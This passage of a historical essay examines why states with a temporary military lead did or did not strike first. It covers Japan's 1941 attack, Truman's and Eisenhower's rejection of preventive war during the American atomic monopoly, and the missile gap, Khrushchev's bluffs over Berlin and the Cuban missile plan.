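Many historians think the naval ratio mattered less to the decision. Record quotes Bruce Russett, who held that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo, and John Toland, who blamed the United States for making China the central issue when it had no vital interest there. BU Today's *75 Years Later, Attack on Pearl Harbor Offers Lessons* (2016) puts more of the blame on Japan, which had overreached in China and refused to give up its gains.

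The timing supports them. Japan had known about the American building programme since July 1940, yet by March 1941 its naval staff had made only a very rough study of a total war against the United States and Britain. Serious planning for such a war began after the embargo, which surprised the Japanese government.

Japan's last offers also suggest that a falling naval ratio alone would not have made it attack in 1941. Under its "Plan B" of November 1941, Japan would have promised not to advance into Southeast Asia beyond Indochina. In return, the United States would have restored trade, supplied oil and stopped obstructing Japan's efforts to settle the war in China on its own terms. The plan did not ask for any limit on American shipbuilding, so even if Washington had accepted it, Japan's naval tonnage would still have been falling towards 30 per cent of America's. Yet Hajime Sugiyama, the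 army chief of staff, told the emperor that he would call off the attack if diplomacy succeeded by the end of November. This evidence is limited, because some who approved the plan may have expected the Americans to reject it.

The embargo is also only a partial explanation. On 2 July, before the freeze, an imperial conference decided to move south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. When Sugiyama listed his reasons against delay on 5 November, he put American arms production first and did not mention oil. The ratio explains why Japan could not hope to do better later, and together with the oil shortage it explains why Japan attacked in December rather than the following spring. The embargo made peace on existing terms seem unbearable, and Japan's refusal to leave China ruled out the terms on which the United States might have lifted the embargo.

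Doubt about victory restrains a state only if its leaders can tolerate waiting. Napoleon III could let his lead in ironclads fade and still hope for British friendship. Japan's leaders found waiting intolerable, partly because of their own aims. Record notes that Japan later grew rich as an American ally dependent on American trade, which the government of 1941 would have regarded as submission. Not every Japanese leader weighed the choice this way. On 29 November Mitsumasa Yonai, an admiral and former prime minister, told the emperor that in trying to avoid gradual poverty, Japan should take care not to fall into sudden ruin.

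## The American atomic monopoly and the rejection of preventive war, 1945–1954

When the Pacific war ended in August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and it had far more bombs than the Soviet Union for years afterward. Some generals, officials and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the American lead shrank. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both refused. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, they knew their advantage was temporary, but they could not work out when it would end from a rival's shipbuilding schedule, as Japan's leaders could.

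### Bombs and bombers

At first, the lead was smaller than most people supposed. The table shows how many atomic bombs the United States had, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
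| 1951 | 438 |
| 1952 | 841 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |
| 1954 | 1,703 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher totals for the early years, such as 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949, perhaps because he counts at a different time of year. By either count, the United States could not have struck more than a few dozen targets before 1948.

The United States was also short of suitable aircraft. In December 1946 it had only 30 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. Their combat radius was about 2,000 miles, so even from overseas bases they could have reached many Soviet targets only on one-way flights. RAND reports that planners had little more than pre-war maps and wartime German intelligence to locate those targets. Bombers with a longer range did not arrive in large numbers until the early 1950s. By March 1954 the air force had 150 long-range B-36s, 685 medium bombers and 540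 tankers for in-flight refueling.

American striking power therefore grew fastest after the monopoly had ended. In 1947 the United States had 13 bombs and the Soviet Union had none. In 1952 the United States had 841 and the Soviet Union, by American estimates, had about 50. This growth gave the United States a reason to wait that Norland did not have in the earlier examples, where the leading state's chance of winning could only fall. In the late 1940s each year of delay brought the Soviet bomb closer, but it also made an American attack more powerful.

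Very few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Truman did not receive a formal briefing on the number until April 1947, and the figure shocked him. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon had written the law that put the bomb under civilian control, but he said only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer.

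### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last.

| Date of forecast | Who made it | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, leaders of American wartime science | A capable country could match American progress in three or four years |
| 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb | In as long as twenty years |
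| October 1946 | The intelligence office that became part of the CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 and had a bomb four years later, so Bush and Conant's forecast was nearly right. The CIA issued its last forecast of the first Soviet bomb three weeks after the Soviets had tested it. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the agency's forecasts became more precise over the years but less accurate.

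The analysts based their forecasts largely on the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the best foreign ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. But from early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts trusted the geological surveys instead. British intelligence also assumed that Soviet uranium was scarce, and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

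They also expected the Soviet Union to take about as long on each step as the United States had. But Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb would work, and they had help from captured German specialists and spies. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that espionage alone saved them a year or two.

In 1946 the analysts admitted that their forecasts were "educated guesswork". Two years later the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in his *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that nobody could determine how far the project had got. He still gave an earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, which is the false precision that Schub warns about. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb most of a year before that date.

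An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. According to Wolk's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000), Defence Secretary Louis Johnson, who had been cutting the military budget, preferred for a while to believe that a Soviet laboratory had blown up by accident.

Bas and Coe assume in their model that a government is willing to attack at some point, and Truman's record gives little sign that he was. If he had meant to attack in the last year of the monopoly, he would have missed his chance, as they suggest.

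### What an atomic attack could achieve

In October 1948 Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked the military chiefs what their planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. A committee of officers from all three services, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force, answered in May 1949. The war plan called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days.

Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected the attacks to kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, with the heaviest losses in oil refining. They did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control of the population. They thought most Soviet citizens would conclude that their government had been right about foreign enemies, and would fight harder. This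 was a reasonable prediction, because the Soviet Union had recently lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering.

The committee also found that the attacks would not seriously impair the Soviet army's initial advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would slow it later. Western planners credited the Soviet Union with about 175 divisions. Many of these were far below full strength, but the United States had shrunk its own forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. According to an Allied intelligence estimate that Harmon and colleagues used, the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, most of Turkey and much of the Middle East within about 90 days. The estimate did not account for atomic attacks, because it was prepared without information on their timing or scale.

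All this assumed that every bomb would reach its target. In January 1950, a separate group of military analysts reported to Truman that 70 to 85 per cent of the bombers would reach their targets, and that their bombs would destroy only half to two thirds of nearby industry.

The Soviet Union could thus retaliate even before it had an atomic bomb, by occupying the countries that the United States most wanted to protect, though it could not reach American cities. For an American president considering preventive war, this threat worked somewhat like a secure second-strike capability.

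Harmon and colleagues wrote that if a war came, the advantages of using the bomb early would be "transcending", because nothing else could damage the Soviet war effort so quickly. Their findings were a reason not to start a war with atomic weapons, but also a reason to rely on them if the Soviet Union started one.

### The Berlin blockade and Soviet risk-taking

During the monopoly, the Soviet Union, rather than the United States, tried to change the existing arrangements in Europe by force. In June 1948 it closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. The three Western powers supplied these sectors by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

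The United States had about 50 atomic bombs when the Berlin blockade began, but no policy on using them. In May 1948 Truman had told the military chiefs to put aside their atomic war plan and prepare a conventional one. He still hoped that other countries would agree to outlaw the bomb, and he doubted that Americans would accept its use for what he called "aggressive purposes". In late July Defense Secretary James Forrestal told the chiefs to resume atomic planning. That month the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb. In September Truman approved a policy that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons but let only the president decide whether to use them. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman said he would use them if it became necessary.

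Some historians have claimed that Forrestal and the leaders of the air force urged a preventive war during the Berlin blockade, but RAND finds no evidence for the claim. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel discuss the question in *War for Peace* (1990), their study of American thinking about preventive war.

The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade. It may have limited how far Stalin went, since Soviet forces obstructed traffic on the ground but did not shoot down the transport planes. But the Soviet Union had just fought an enormous war, which gave it other reasons to avoid another one. The CIA's analysts thought so at the time, and repeatedly advised that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West.

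Events after 1949 suggest that the American atomic monopoly had restrained Stalin to some degree. According to Burr, having the bomb encouraged Stalin to support Kim Il-sung's plan to invade South Korea, which he approved in early 1950. The communists had also just won the civil war in China, so it is hard to tell how much the Soviet bomb influenced his decision. Stalin still kept Soviet ground troops out of the war.

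The Soviet Union had responded to the American lead mainly by building its own bomb in secret. Stalin wanted to hide even the successful test, to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its programme. After the Americans detected the test, Truman expanded production of atomic bombs and approved work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.

### The advocates of preventive war

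Calls to use the monopoly began within months of the war's end. In January 1946 Groves told Congress there must be either an enforceable world agreement against atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its allies. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the army's air forces, said the only defence against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". In 1948 staff and students at the Air War College concluded that only military action before the Soviet Union had the bomb would make the United States secure.

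In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American military leaders. They often expressed it cryptically because Americans liked to think that their country never struck first.

Other advocates hoped that a threat would be enough. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. Perkins shows in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war between 1945 and 1948, and later, for a time, denied it. Russell wanted the West to force the Soviet Union into a world government while only the West had the bomb, because he thought the alternative was a later war that would destroy everyone. Winston Churchill, then out of office, held similar views.

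An ultimatum could have succeeded without a war only if the Soviet Union gave up its atomic programme for good, and the United States could not have bound itself to make no further demands afterwards. Both governments had already run into this problem in 1946, when the United States proposed to hand atomic energy over to an international authority. Under the proposal, the United States would have kept its bombs until the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed when neither government would give way.

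The Korean War revived calls for preventive war. On 25 August 1950, two months after North Korea invaded the South, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told a crowd at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be ready to start a war and become an aggressor "for peace". Journalists suspected that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had prompted the speech. A few days later Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air University told an Alabama newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic sites in a week if ordered to, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation.

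Truman reprimanded Matthews, and the air force removed Anderson from his command. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, proposed leaving Korea, fighting China from the air and sea, and bombing the Soviet Union with atomic weapons if it joined in. Truman wrote back that this was "Top Secret malarky". Yet his diary shows that he considered sending Stalin an atomic ultimatum to end the Korean War, though he never did so.

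### The rejection in NSC-68

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that he did so on 31 January 1950, the day he decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and that officials on the State Department's planning staff worked on it. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which Truman received in April and approved in September, after the Korean War had begun.

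NSC 68 considered four courses of action: continuing existing policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, or building up Western strength much faster. It recommended the last. It described the Soviet Union as driven by a fanatical faith and bent on ruling the world, but gave several reasons against war. An atomic attack would be powerful but probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. Many people, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Even if the United States won, it would find it difficult to create a satisfactory international order afterwards.

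The drafters did allow for preemption. If the Soviet Union was about to attack, they wanted American forces to strike first if possible.

### Eisenhower's doubts about waiting

By the time Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States had many more bombs, and the Soviet Union had few means of delivering its own to American cities. That spring a committee organising a review of strategy suggested studying an ultimatum that would give the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. Eisenhower's senior advisers refused to consider it.

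In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, only nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes this as a second shock to American intelligence. The air force's chief of staff, Nathan Twining, warned the other chiefs that month that the country would soon be in a "militarily unmanageable" position. In May 1954 a study group working for the chiefs went further and advised Eisenhower to consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to seriously threaten the United States.

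Eisenhower considered preventive war more seriously than Truman had. On 8 September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. The government would then have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war "at the most propitious moment". Powell's theory allows for a war started for this reason. In December 1953 Churchill, the British prime minister, told Eisenhower that if the Soviet Union really meant to destroy the free nations, perhaps the allies should act before it had as many bombs as the United States. Eisenhower replied that perhaps, logically, they ought to consider it. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and said that he had never raised the question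 facetiously.

Eisenhower could not see what would follow a victory over the Soviet Union. He told the National Security Council that occupying the country would be far beyond American resources, and he once remarked that "the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one". In January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war and any act meant to provoke a war, though like Truman he kept open the option of striking first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

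### Why neither president attacked

The shortage of bombs only partly explains why the United States rejected preventive war. According to RAND, most opponents of preventive war did not know how few bombs there were, while several generals who favored it did. The stockpile also grew more than a hundredfold between 1947 and 1954 without a change in policy, although the Soviet Union had its own bombs by the end of that period. The United States never had hundreds of bombs while the Soviet Union had no prospect of any, so nobody can know what Truman would have done with a thousand bombs in 1947.

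Doubt about the results of an attack lasted longer. The United States had far more bombs by the mid-1950s, which made an attack much more destructive but did not make victory much more likely. In February 1955 the chiefs' analysts estimated that an atomic offensive would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc and destroy nearly all of its industry, but they still could not promise that it would destroy the Soviet bombers before they took off, or that Western forces could hold Central Europe for more than a month or two.

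Moral objections were strong and came from people who disagreed about much else. Henry Stimson, who as secretary of war had overseen the bombing of Hiroshima, said that Americans would be "terribly miscast" as conquerors. Truman wrote in his memoirs that he had always opposed even the thought of preventive war. These public statements may have been partly for show, but General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, wrote much the same in a private memorandum after hearing the 1954 proposal to provoke a war. In a poll that year, 75 per cent of Americans opposed going to war while the country still had the advantage in bombs, and less than 14 per cent supported it.

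*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon has released, calls this aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason for American restraint. Scott Silverstone similarly argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that a norm against preventive war constrained both presidents. The objection was specifically to striking first, since the same governments planned to bomb seventy cities if the Soviet Union began a war. But Eisenhower's letter to Dulles shows that a leader could also see starting a war as a moral duty.

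War-weariness helps explain the rejection of preventive war mainly in the first few years. Americans wanted their soldiers home in 1945, and the government demobilized, but five years later the country was fighting in Korea and rearming rapidly. Even then, only 14 per cent of Americans polled in July 1950 wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union.

The United States also had little to gain from overturning an international order that it was building itself. It was paying to rebuild Western Europe and had founded an alliance there in 1949. A preventive war would have exposed those countries to a Soviet invasion, as their governments knew. In July 1950, American officials asked the British whether to respond to Chinese intervention in Korea by attacking the Soviet Union, and found no support. A country satisfied with the existing order may still consider preventive war, as Fisher's proposal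 to destroy the German fleet shows. American satisfaction with the order discouraged preventive war mostly because such a war would have ruined the order it was meant to protect.

Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that preventive war was more than a fringe idea. He finds that worry about the changing nuclear balance influenced American strategy from 1949 to 1954, including how much risk the government would take. In the winter of 1950–51 the government thought it was too weak for a general war and avoided widening the one in Korea. By 1953 it had rearmed and was more willing to escalate, and the Eisenhower administration threatened to use atomic weapons against China. On this view, the window of opportunity led the United States to bargain more aggressively but not to attack.

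### Which doubts restrained the United States

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, cautions that good historians are wary of drawing general lessons, and he notes the difficulty of a "history that never happened". Truman and Eisenhower had several sufficient reasons not to attack, so removing one would probably not have changed the outcome. The debate still shows which doubts people used as arguments and which they ignored.

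Doubt about how long the lead would last did little to restrain anyone. Nobody prominent in the debate argued that the country should wait because the Soviet bomb might be decades away. Groves expected the longest monopoly, and he was among the first to want to enforce it. When the monopoly ended earlier than expected, the advocates of preventive war moved their deadline. At first they wanted to act before the Soviet Union had one bomb, then before it had enough to devastate the United States, and finally before it had hydrogen bombs in quantity. When a lead ends depends on what its holder fears, so better intelligence about the first Soviet test would have resolved only part of the uncertainty.

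The number of American atomic bombs was secret. Most of the citizens and politicians who did not know it opposed preventive war, even though they probably imagined a much stronger arsenal. The air force generals knew how weak the arsenal was, but this did not discourage them from supporting preventive war. Their interest in a strategy that favoured bombers may have helped them overlook the problem.

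Doubt about conversion had the most influence. It appears in Harmon's findings, in NSC-68 and in Eisenhower's remarks about occupation. But much of this doubt was closer to confidence that a war would go badly than to uncertainty about its outcome. Advocates of preventive war would have had a better argument if Harmon and his colleagues had written that the Soviet Union might well collapse after the first week, or might fight on for years. Japan's leaders had a similar argument in 1941, when they could point to the chance that Americans would tire of the war.

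Japan's leaders also doubted that they could win, and attacked because they thought waiting was worse. Truman and Eisenhower could wait, because the Soviet Union was not cutting off America's oil and their intelligence analysts did not share Moltke's certainty that war was coming anyway. Eisenhower was less sure than Truman that the country could bear the burden of waiting indefinitely, and he was the one who kept returning to the question of preventive war.

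## The missile gap: how an apparent Soviet lead was used, 1957–1962

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. No country could stop such a missile in flight. In October a similar rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and in November another launched a satellite about six times heavier. The United States had not yet successfully tested an ICBM or launched a satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that would soon leave their bombers and cities exposed.

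The Soviet Union was ahead in testing missiles, but it deployed very few, and by 1961 the United States had many more. During these years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made threats based on a lead in deployed missiles that his country did not have.

### The forecasts and the missiles

American intelligence agencies had little evidence about the Soviet missile programme. In December 1957 the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* forecast that the Soviet Union would have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. The forecasters admitted that they did not know which factories were making the missiles and had no direct evidence of launching sites. They had picked 500 arbitrarily, then worked out that Soviet industry could produce that many if the government gave the programme a very high priority.

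Soviet missile testing went more slowly than US intelligence agencies had expected. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a panel of missile experts had predicted 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. When the panel met in August, it counted only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies lowered their forecasts, though they still expected hundreds of missiles.

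The table compares later forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the number American analysts eventually established. Its figures come from Parkinson and Potter and from two of the original estimates in the State Department's published records, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* from August 1960 and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* from September 1961.

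| Date and author of the forecast | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | | 200 |
| August 1960, director of the CIA | | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | | 700 |
| June 1961, most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
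| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

The analysts could detect test flights but not missile bases, and they assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy what it was testing. But the first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon, because crews could not leave fuel in it for long and each launcher needed a lot of support equipment. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile.

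In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force thought the search had missed the bases, while the Army's intelligence chief took the failure to find them as evidence that there were few. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, which would have been hard to hide. But American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and they stopped flying over it after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960.

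The armed services also had a financial interest in the forecasts. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest ones came from the Air Force, the service most likely to get more money if the threat was large. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. These turned out to be the most accurate, but that does not prove the Army and Navy had better information.

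Democrats hoping to win the presidency in 1960 accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, one of them, Senator John F. Kennedy, consistently misdescribed the trend. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that the government kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office.

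### Khrushchev's threats over Berlin

Khrushchev encouraged American fears. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs and could strike an aggressor anywhere in the world. Sputnik had made such boasts believable. That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production.

Khrushchev combined his missile boasts with pressure on West Berlin. In November 1958 he gave the United States, Britain and France six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, which would have ended their military presence there. West Berlin had more than two million people and was surrounded by East Germany, and Western troops could not have defended it for long. Zelikow (2018), in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, explains that the United States protected the city by threatening to turn a war over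 Berlin into a nuclear war. To make that threat convincing, Americans had to believe, or pretend to believe, that their nuclear forces were greatly superior, which would be much harder if they thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs.

Horelick and Rush's *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965) treats the boasts as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain, and contrasts what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done. Kremlin records that became available later support this view. *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), which Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali wrote using these records, describes how Khrushchev wanted to bring disputes to the edge of war but no further. He compared this to a wineglass so full that the wine curved above the rim.

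In a HistoryNet interview about the book, one of the two historians says Khrushchev knew his country was far weaker but believed bluffing could still get him what he wanted. Khrushchev never thought the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war. Making speeches about missiles also cost less than building them, and he wanted to move resources from the armed forces to the civilian economy.

Khrushchev may have had a defensive motive as well. George and Smoke (1974), in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, note that the NATO allies decided in December 1957 to station American-controlled nuclear missiles in Europe, and that by late 1958 such weapons were about to arrive in West Germany. If Khrushchev was trying to stop the deployment, he might have made demands about Germany even without Sputnik.

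The threats achieved little. The six months passed without a treaty. In June 1961 Khrushchev met President Kennedy in Vienna and set a new deadline of December. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall to stop its people from leaving through the city. Khrushchev dropped the deadline on 17 October, and according to a Hudson Institute review of Fursenko and Naftali's book, he insisted that he had issued the ultimatum to get the wall. Western troops stayed in Berlin. East Germany built the wall on territory it already controlled, so Khrushchev may not have needed an imaginary missile force to get it.

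The bluff also provoked an American build-up. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was soon well ahead. Stalin had tried to hide his first atomic test to avoid this kind of reaction. But exaggeration may have given Khrushchev some protection, because a country that already seems to have many missiles does not look like an easy target for preventive war.

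### How the real balance came out

To rule out a large Soviet missile force, American analysts needed photographs of every place where the missiles might be. In August 1960 the first successful satellite in the American Corona programme produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year, satellite photographs showed that many suspected missile bases were either not missile bases or still at an early stage of construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the large Soviet ICBM force was a hoax.

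On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and predicted little growth in the coming months. They also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. America's allies were therefore in much more danger from Soviet missiles than the United States was.

Four days later Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had promoted the idea of the missile gap, published the main finding. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told business leaders that the United States could retaliate so powerfully that provoking it would be "an act of self-destruction". Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, writes that Kennedy approved the speech to press Khrushchev to negotiate. Khrushchev had dropped his Berlin deadline four days before the speech,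 so the speech cannot explain that decision. Alsop's column might have influenced him, but so might the Berlin Wall and the West's refusal to give way.

### Missiles in Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed secretly sending nuclear missiles to Cuba, from which medium-range weapons could reach the United States. According to the Hudson Institute review, he planned to send 40, twice as many as could then hit America from Soviet territory. Parkinson and Potter count 38 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1962, but even by that count the plan would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles that could reach the United States.

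Zelikow connects the plan to Khrushchev's failed bluff through an incident on 12 May, when Khrushchev met Kennedy's press secretary and was furious about an article by the journalist Stewart Alsop. The Kennedy administration had used Alsop to publicise its nuclear superiority and its readiness to fight a nuclear war over Berlin. The following week, by his account, Khrushchev thought of putting missiles in Cuba, which neither the Cubans nor his defence officials had requested. In the HistoryNet interview, the historian likewise calls the plan an attempt to close a Soviet window of vulnerability.

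Historians disagree about what Khrushchev meant to do with the missiles. Zelikow thinks Khrushchev mainly wanted to use them to force the West out of Berlin. The Soviet Union expected to finish deploying the missiles in November 1962, and it warned American and West German leaders that it would settle the Berlin question that month. Soviet leaders discussed both plans at one meeting on 1 July, and Zelikow finds it hard to believe that they saw no connection.

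Don Munton and David Welch, whom Zelikow quotes, call the Berlin explanation "by far the least plausible" because no document or testimony supports it. The notes of the 21 May meeting, where Khrushchev formally introduced the idea, list it under assistance to Cuba. Khrushchev had reason to worry about an invasion, since the United States had backed a failed one by Cuban exiles in April 1961. Zelikow replies that Kennedy had decided by March 1962 not to invade, and that Cuban intelligence did not expect him to. But Khrushchev may have expected an invasion even if the Cubans did not. Fursenko and Naftali take the middle position that Khrushchev first saw the missiles as a solution to all his problems and later concentrated on Berlin.

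The loss of the bluff better explains why Khrushchev wanted missiles that could actually hit the United States than how he intended to use them. If he had cared only about defending Cuba, he could have relied on the troops and short-range weapons he also sent.

The plan failed because a U-2 photographed the missile sites in October, before the missiles were ready. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. He never made the demand over Berlin that he had planned for November. A CIA (1964) staff study called the conception of the venture "radically defective".

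Better American intelligence ended Khrushchev's bluff but did not at first make him more cautious. He had previously relied on threats in speeches, but in 1962 he sent nuclear weapons to Cuba and came much closer to war.

### Why the United States did not strike first

By September 1961 American officials knew they had a large lead and had a fair idea of when it would shrink. The intelligence agencies expected a new Soviet ICBM to be ready in the second half of 1962. The United States was about to have 189 ballistic missiles of various ranges, and with its bombers it could deliver about 3,400 nuclear weapons.

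These American figures come from Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff. On 5 September he sent General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, a study of a possible first strike, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961). He objected that the existing war plan would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population if the United States used its full force. He doubted that a president would order this after losing a battle in Germany, and he thought Soviet retaliation against American and European cities would be inevitable.

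Kaysen suggested planning a much smaller attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. A few dozen bombers would fly in low to avoid detection, and he thought the attack would probably kill between 500,000 and a million people. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet Union retaliated against Western ones.

Kaysen wanted the option in case Western forces were already losing a ground war over Berlin. He was not proposing a preventive war. He mainly argued that the existing plan was too destructive, not that the American lead would soon fade.

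He thought the attack had a fair chance of substantial success, but he listed many ways it could go wrong. He believed there were at most eight ICBM sites, and the Americans could target only four of them. Soviet bombers might move to other bases or already be in the air, and missile submarines might be at sea. The Soviet Union could launch much of its force if it detected the attack early, and some weapons might escape even a well-executed raid. He estimated that bombers carried more than three quarters of the explosive power of the Soviet long-range force, so learning that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs removed only part of the danger.

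Kennedy saw a summary of the study. On 19 September, Taylor passed on to the military chiefs a list of questions that Burr thinks reflected Kennedy's concerns. They included whether a limited first strike was feasible, whether the United States could avoid bombing cities, and what would happen after a false alarm. The next day Kennedy met General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. Power recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable, but only after the United States had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. He did not believe the new estimate of the Soviet missile force. He suspected that the Soviet Union had missiles he could not yet bomb, and he wanted U-2 flights to resume.

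Kennedy also asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. A week later the chiefs answered that it would take five to ten minutes if the crews were on alert and had fuelled the missiles, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby. An attack that would catch missiles on routine standby still on the ground could therefore arrive too late if the crews were on alert and the missiles were fuelled.

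On 11 October, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the existing war plan, and Burr interprets his reply as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal. Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, since the plan already allowed for preemption. Six days later Khrushchev dropped his deadline, and the situation Kaysen had in mind became less likely.

Burr could not establish whether Kennedy saw Lemnitzer's reply. Fear of retaliation is therefore a likely but undocumented reason for Kennedy's restraint. Kennedy's questions suggest that he took the danger seriously, and Burr finds that he was more interested in avoiding the use of nuclear weapons than in the first-strike plan.

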